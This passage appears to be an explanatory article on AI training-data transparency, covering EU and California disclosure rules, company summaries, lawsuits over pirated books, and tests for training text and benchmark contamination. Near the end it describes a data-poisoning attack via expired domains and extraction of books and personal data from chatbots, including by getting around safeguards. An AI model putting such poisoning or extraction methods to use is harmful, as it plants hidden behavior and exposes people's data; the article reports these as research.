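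Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute in 2024 and didn't in 2025. But we can't tell precisely from the index how much of the overall decline is real.

### The EU's compulsory summary

Under the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Companies have to give more detail about some sources than others:

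| Source | What the company must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Sellers, prices and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that aren't public |
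| Pages it crawled itself | Crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and the other 90% of domains |
| User data | Which of its services supplied the data | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Names of internal models |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, used to train the model. If this threshold had applied to GPT-3, OpenAI might not have had to name Wikipedia, which supplied 3 billion tokens compared with 410 billion from Common Crawl. Yet OpenAI thought Wikipedia valuable enough to go through it 3.4 times during training.

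Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that gets its web pages there can name the archive without listing any domains. A company that uses its own crawler must list 10% of the domains it collected text from, which would be 600,000 out of 6 million. Small companies only have to list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Companies disclose the amount of training text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The blogger Maynard points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fall in the same range as an open model with three billion parameters.

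The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and must explain any gaps they can't fill. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form properly and can impose fines, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

For the first year, the AI Office couldn't enforce the rule, and the leading companies largely ignored it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions in the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models.

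Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five proper summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. They used 242 measures to assess whether each was clear, complete and useful to someone who wanted to act on it. They report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four passed and one, for Microsoft's Phi, failed. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Mozilla, which supported the study and employs Gahntz, campaigns for an open internet, but anyone could have disproved that last finding by producing a summary from one of the three companies.

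### What the leading companies published

The threat of fines at least got companies to publish something. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. Google published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro in July, about eight months after releasing the model in the EU.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, run by Blankvoort and Pandit's group in Dublin, listed 80 training-data summaries on 2 December. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but lacked one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are on neither list. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases "in the model lifecycle", which may be meant to include GPT-6.2 Astra.

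These disclosures come from five leading companies' 2026 summaries: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, and Anthropic's and Meta's summaries, both titled *Public Summary of Training Content*. The tracker assigned the grades, first for transparency and then for usefulness, and they have no legal force.

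| Company and model | Date in 2026 | Public datasets named | User data from | Synthetic data from | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | Common Crawl | ChatGPT, Codex | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed models | C+, D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | 2 July | None | Google products, such as Gemini | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed models | C+, C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 23 July | Common Crawl | No list of services | No list of models | C, D+ |
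| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 July | None | Facebook, Instagram | Unnamed models | C, D+ |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 12 August | None | Grok, X, Cursor | Grok 4.3 and unnamed models | C, C |

The summaries do contain some new facts. SpaceXAI, for example, used anonymised data from people's work in Cursor, a coding tool, to develop Grok 4.6. OpenAI has confirmed that earlier GPT models generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

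But none of the five companies published the required list of domains. OpenAI and Google describe kinds of website instead, Meta links to a page about its crawlers, and SpaceXAI names only X, its own social network. *Enforcement day is here!*, an August review by AI Accountability Lab, found no such list in any company's summary. It also criticised companies for naming Common Crawl without saying which months' crawls they used, which publishers need to know to check whether their pages were included. According to the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic describes its crawler adequately but not the content it collected.

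Some answers are hard to interpret. The Commission asks developers to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether they have licences from rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other". It explains that its partnerships may include access to archives, so readers can't tell whether a partner's articles were in the training data. OpenAI also says its crawling began in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. It may have included pages that others had collected, but those belong in a different part of the form.

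Meta reports its images and audio in tokens, although the form asks for numbers of images and hours of sound. Google writes that models in the Gemini 3 family supplied synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, but does not specify which model trained which.

Several small developers did much better. Pleias, a French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, received A grades. This shows that the form is workable, but these developers risk less by filling it in because they built their models largely on open data. For a frontier company, a full answer might give evidence to people who want to sue.

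### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary must give twelve kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when they collected it.

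California asks developers about personal information in all their training datasets, while the EU's form mentions it only in the descriptions of some public and private datasets. But California's law names no regulator to check the answers and sets no specific penalty. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted broad descriptions without details of individual datasets. The companies could argue that the law requires no more, because it calls for a "high-level summary".

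*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares what lawmakers want from training-data disclosure rules to nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a nutrition label by measuring the sugar in a packet of biscuits, but nobody outside the company can measure how much of a model's training data came from newspapers.

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. One weakness in xAI's argument was that it hadn't identified specific secrets that the law would expose.

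### The case for secrecy

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern. The mixture of data and how a company filters it affect how good its model is, and competitors would learn a lot from a list of the tasks it paid experts to write. But that doesn't justify hiding the names of big websites that every competitor also crawls. The EU's form already lets companies keep the mixture, the licence terms and most private suppliers secret.

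Developers are probably vague about books and news mainly because of legal exposure. In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, as a source. Authors sued that July, and companies had little reason to be so candid again. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the training-data summaries the EU requires could create legal risks for developers elsewhere. Legal risk explains companies' silence, but it is a poor reason for governments to permit it, since companies that broke the law would benefit most, and those that believe their training is legal can defend it in court.

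Privacy would be a strong objection to publishing a whole corpus, which might contain people's addresses or medical details, but it is a weak objection to publishing a list of sources. Developers could also let people search for their own names or works without releasing the data. The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that matches passages in its Olmo models' answers to text in their training data.

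Security is a stronger reason not to name sources. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could plant hidden behavior in models of every size they tested. An attacker who knew which obscure sites a developer used could buy one whose registration had expired and fill it with such documents. Companies could therefore reasonably send the names of small sites to a regulator instead of publishing them, but this reasoning doesn't apply to large sites, which attackers already know developers use.

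### What lawsuits have revealed

In a lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. Authors used it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which they filed in 2024. Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 describes Anthropic's book collections in far more detail than the company had ever published:

- Books3, with 196,640 books, which a co-founder downloaded in early 2021
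- at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, in June 2021
- at least two million copies from another pirate collection in July 2022
- millions of printed books that Anthropic later bought, cut apart and scanned

Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on the authors' books and scan books it had bought, but could not lawfully keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The list of works shows what Anthropic downloaded, not what it used to train any particular Claude model.

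Documents released in January 2026 revealed more about the scanning, which Anthropic called Project Panama. One internal plan read, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic's *Model training notice* now lists "physical texts" among the data the company may obtain from third parties, but a reader who hadn't followed the case would be unlikely to guess that this could mean millions of books.

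Discovery in a case brought by authors has also helped explain GPT-3's "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI had used Library Genesis for datasets with those names and deleted them in 2022. The court then had to consider whether OpenAI could keep its reasons for deleting them confidential.

In the authors' case against Meta, internal messages showed staff discussing the use of Library Genesis and raising the matter with Mark Zuckerberg. Meta won in June 2025, largely because the authors hadn't shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but the messages remained public.

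Evidence from one lawsuit can also lead to another. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, after evidence from *Bartz* suggested that the company had downloaded songbooks from pirate sites. Reddit's 2025 lawsuit over the alleged scraping of its users' comments could reveal similar details about web data.

Lawsuits reveal training data slowly and unevenly. The public learned in 2025 about downloads Anthropic made in 2021, and by then the company had replaced its models several times. Much of the evidence stays under seal, and a settlement usually stops further disclosure. Lawyers also look for works their clients own, so they may never ask about a dataset without a wealthy or organised owner.

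### Testing a model for its training text

Researchers can also look for evidence in the model itself. In a *membership inference* test, they try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. A simple version uses the probability the model gave each token:

score = average of log(probability of each token, given the text before it)

A higher score means the text was more predictable to the model, perhaps because the model was trained on it. But a clichéd press release can also be predictable to a model that wasn't trained on it. Shi and colleagues' *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) tries to reduce this problem by averaging over only the least likely tokens, since unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

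Researchers often measure such tests by the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the corpus. A useless test gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Shi and colleagues' method averaged 72% on Wikipedia articles. But the training articles were older than the others, so a test could do well by recognising old events. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues compared texts of more similar origin and found that most tests barely beat guessing.

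Even a somewhat better test would mislead a publisher who used it to check individual articles. Suppose 1,000 of the publisher's 10,000 articles are in the corpus, and the test flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 200 articles correctly and 450 incorrectly, so more than two-thirds of the flagged articles will not be in the corpus.

Pooling the results across many articles works better. A publisher that suspects a developer trained on 1,000 particular articles can compare them with 1,000 similar drafts that it never published. If the same test flagged about 200 of the articles and 50 of the drafts, that would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the articles. But the drafts have to resemble the articles closely, and few publishers have a suitable set. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

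*Extraction*, in which researchers get a model to reproduce long passages, gives much more convincing evidence because a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually broke off and produced other text, including real people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages that matched text on the web word for word.

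Extracting memorised text from a model misses most of its training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was 0.13%. The low figure doesn't show that Meta left the novel out of the training data, because models mostly memorise text that appears there many times.

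Safeguards also make it harder to tell what a model was trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. We can't conclude that OpenAI trained on less of the book, since GPT-4.1 may have been better at refusing.

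Extraction also doesn't show where the developer got the text. A famous paragraph could have come from a bought copy, a pirate site or fan pages. Courts may not always need to know the source. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs.

### Copyright and personal data

These limits leave copyright holders in a weak position. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply publishers' opt-outs to public web datasets as well as to its own crawler, but a newspaper can't check this from the summary. The EU encourages but doesn't require companies to tell rightsholders, on request, whether they crawled a given site. A rightsholder who sues has to prove in a national court that the developer used its work.

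Individuals have little chance of finding out whether a training corpus contains their personal information. If a chatbot correctly gives someone's home town, it may have learned it in training, found it in a web search or guessed. If it can't give the answer, the information may still have been in the corpus. OpenAI and SpaceXAI both say they filter their data to reduce personal information, but neither reports how much remains. A regulator with access to the corpus could estimate the amount by searching a random sample, but nobody can do this from the published summaries.

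### Test questions in the training data

For anyone who tracks AI progress, the most important missing fact may be whether a model's training data included the test questions. Neither the EU nor California specifically asks developers to disclose this, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately did so.

A developer can check whether its training data contains benchmark questions by searching for matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each test question and looked for exact matches. This method is fast, but it can flag a harmless shared phrase and miss a reworded or translated question. Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. Its scores rose to about GPT-4's level on several benchmarks, and searches for matching text didn't find the reworded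 questions.

Outsiders have to use indirect methods to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark. Oren and colleagues' *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order of the questions. Benchmarks often come as a file in an arbitrary order, and a model that hasn't seen the file should assign that order no special probability. If researchers compare the published order with 99 random ones, such a model would rate the published order most probable only 1% of the time, by chance. Unlike most detection methods, this one has a known rate of false alarms, but it will miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

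Another option is to write new questions of the same kind. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models had little or no drop, which is reassuring about their maths scores but doesn't show whether other benchmarks have the same problem.

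In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, partly because leading models from several companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions. Earlier improvements on the test may therefore have come partly from memorization, and outsiders can't calculate how much.

The usual reasons for keeping training data secret hardly apply to its overlap with benchmarks. A company could report that 3% of a benchmark's questions appeared in its corpus, and give the model's score with and without them, without naming its sources. OpenAI published such figures for GPT-4 in 2023, in a report that withheld nearly everything else about the training data.
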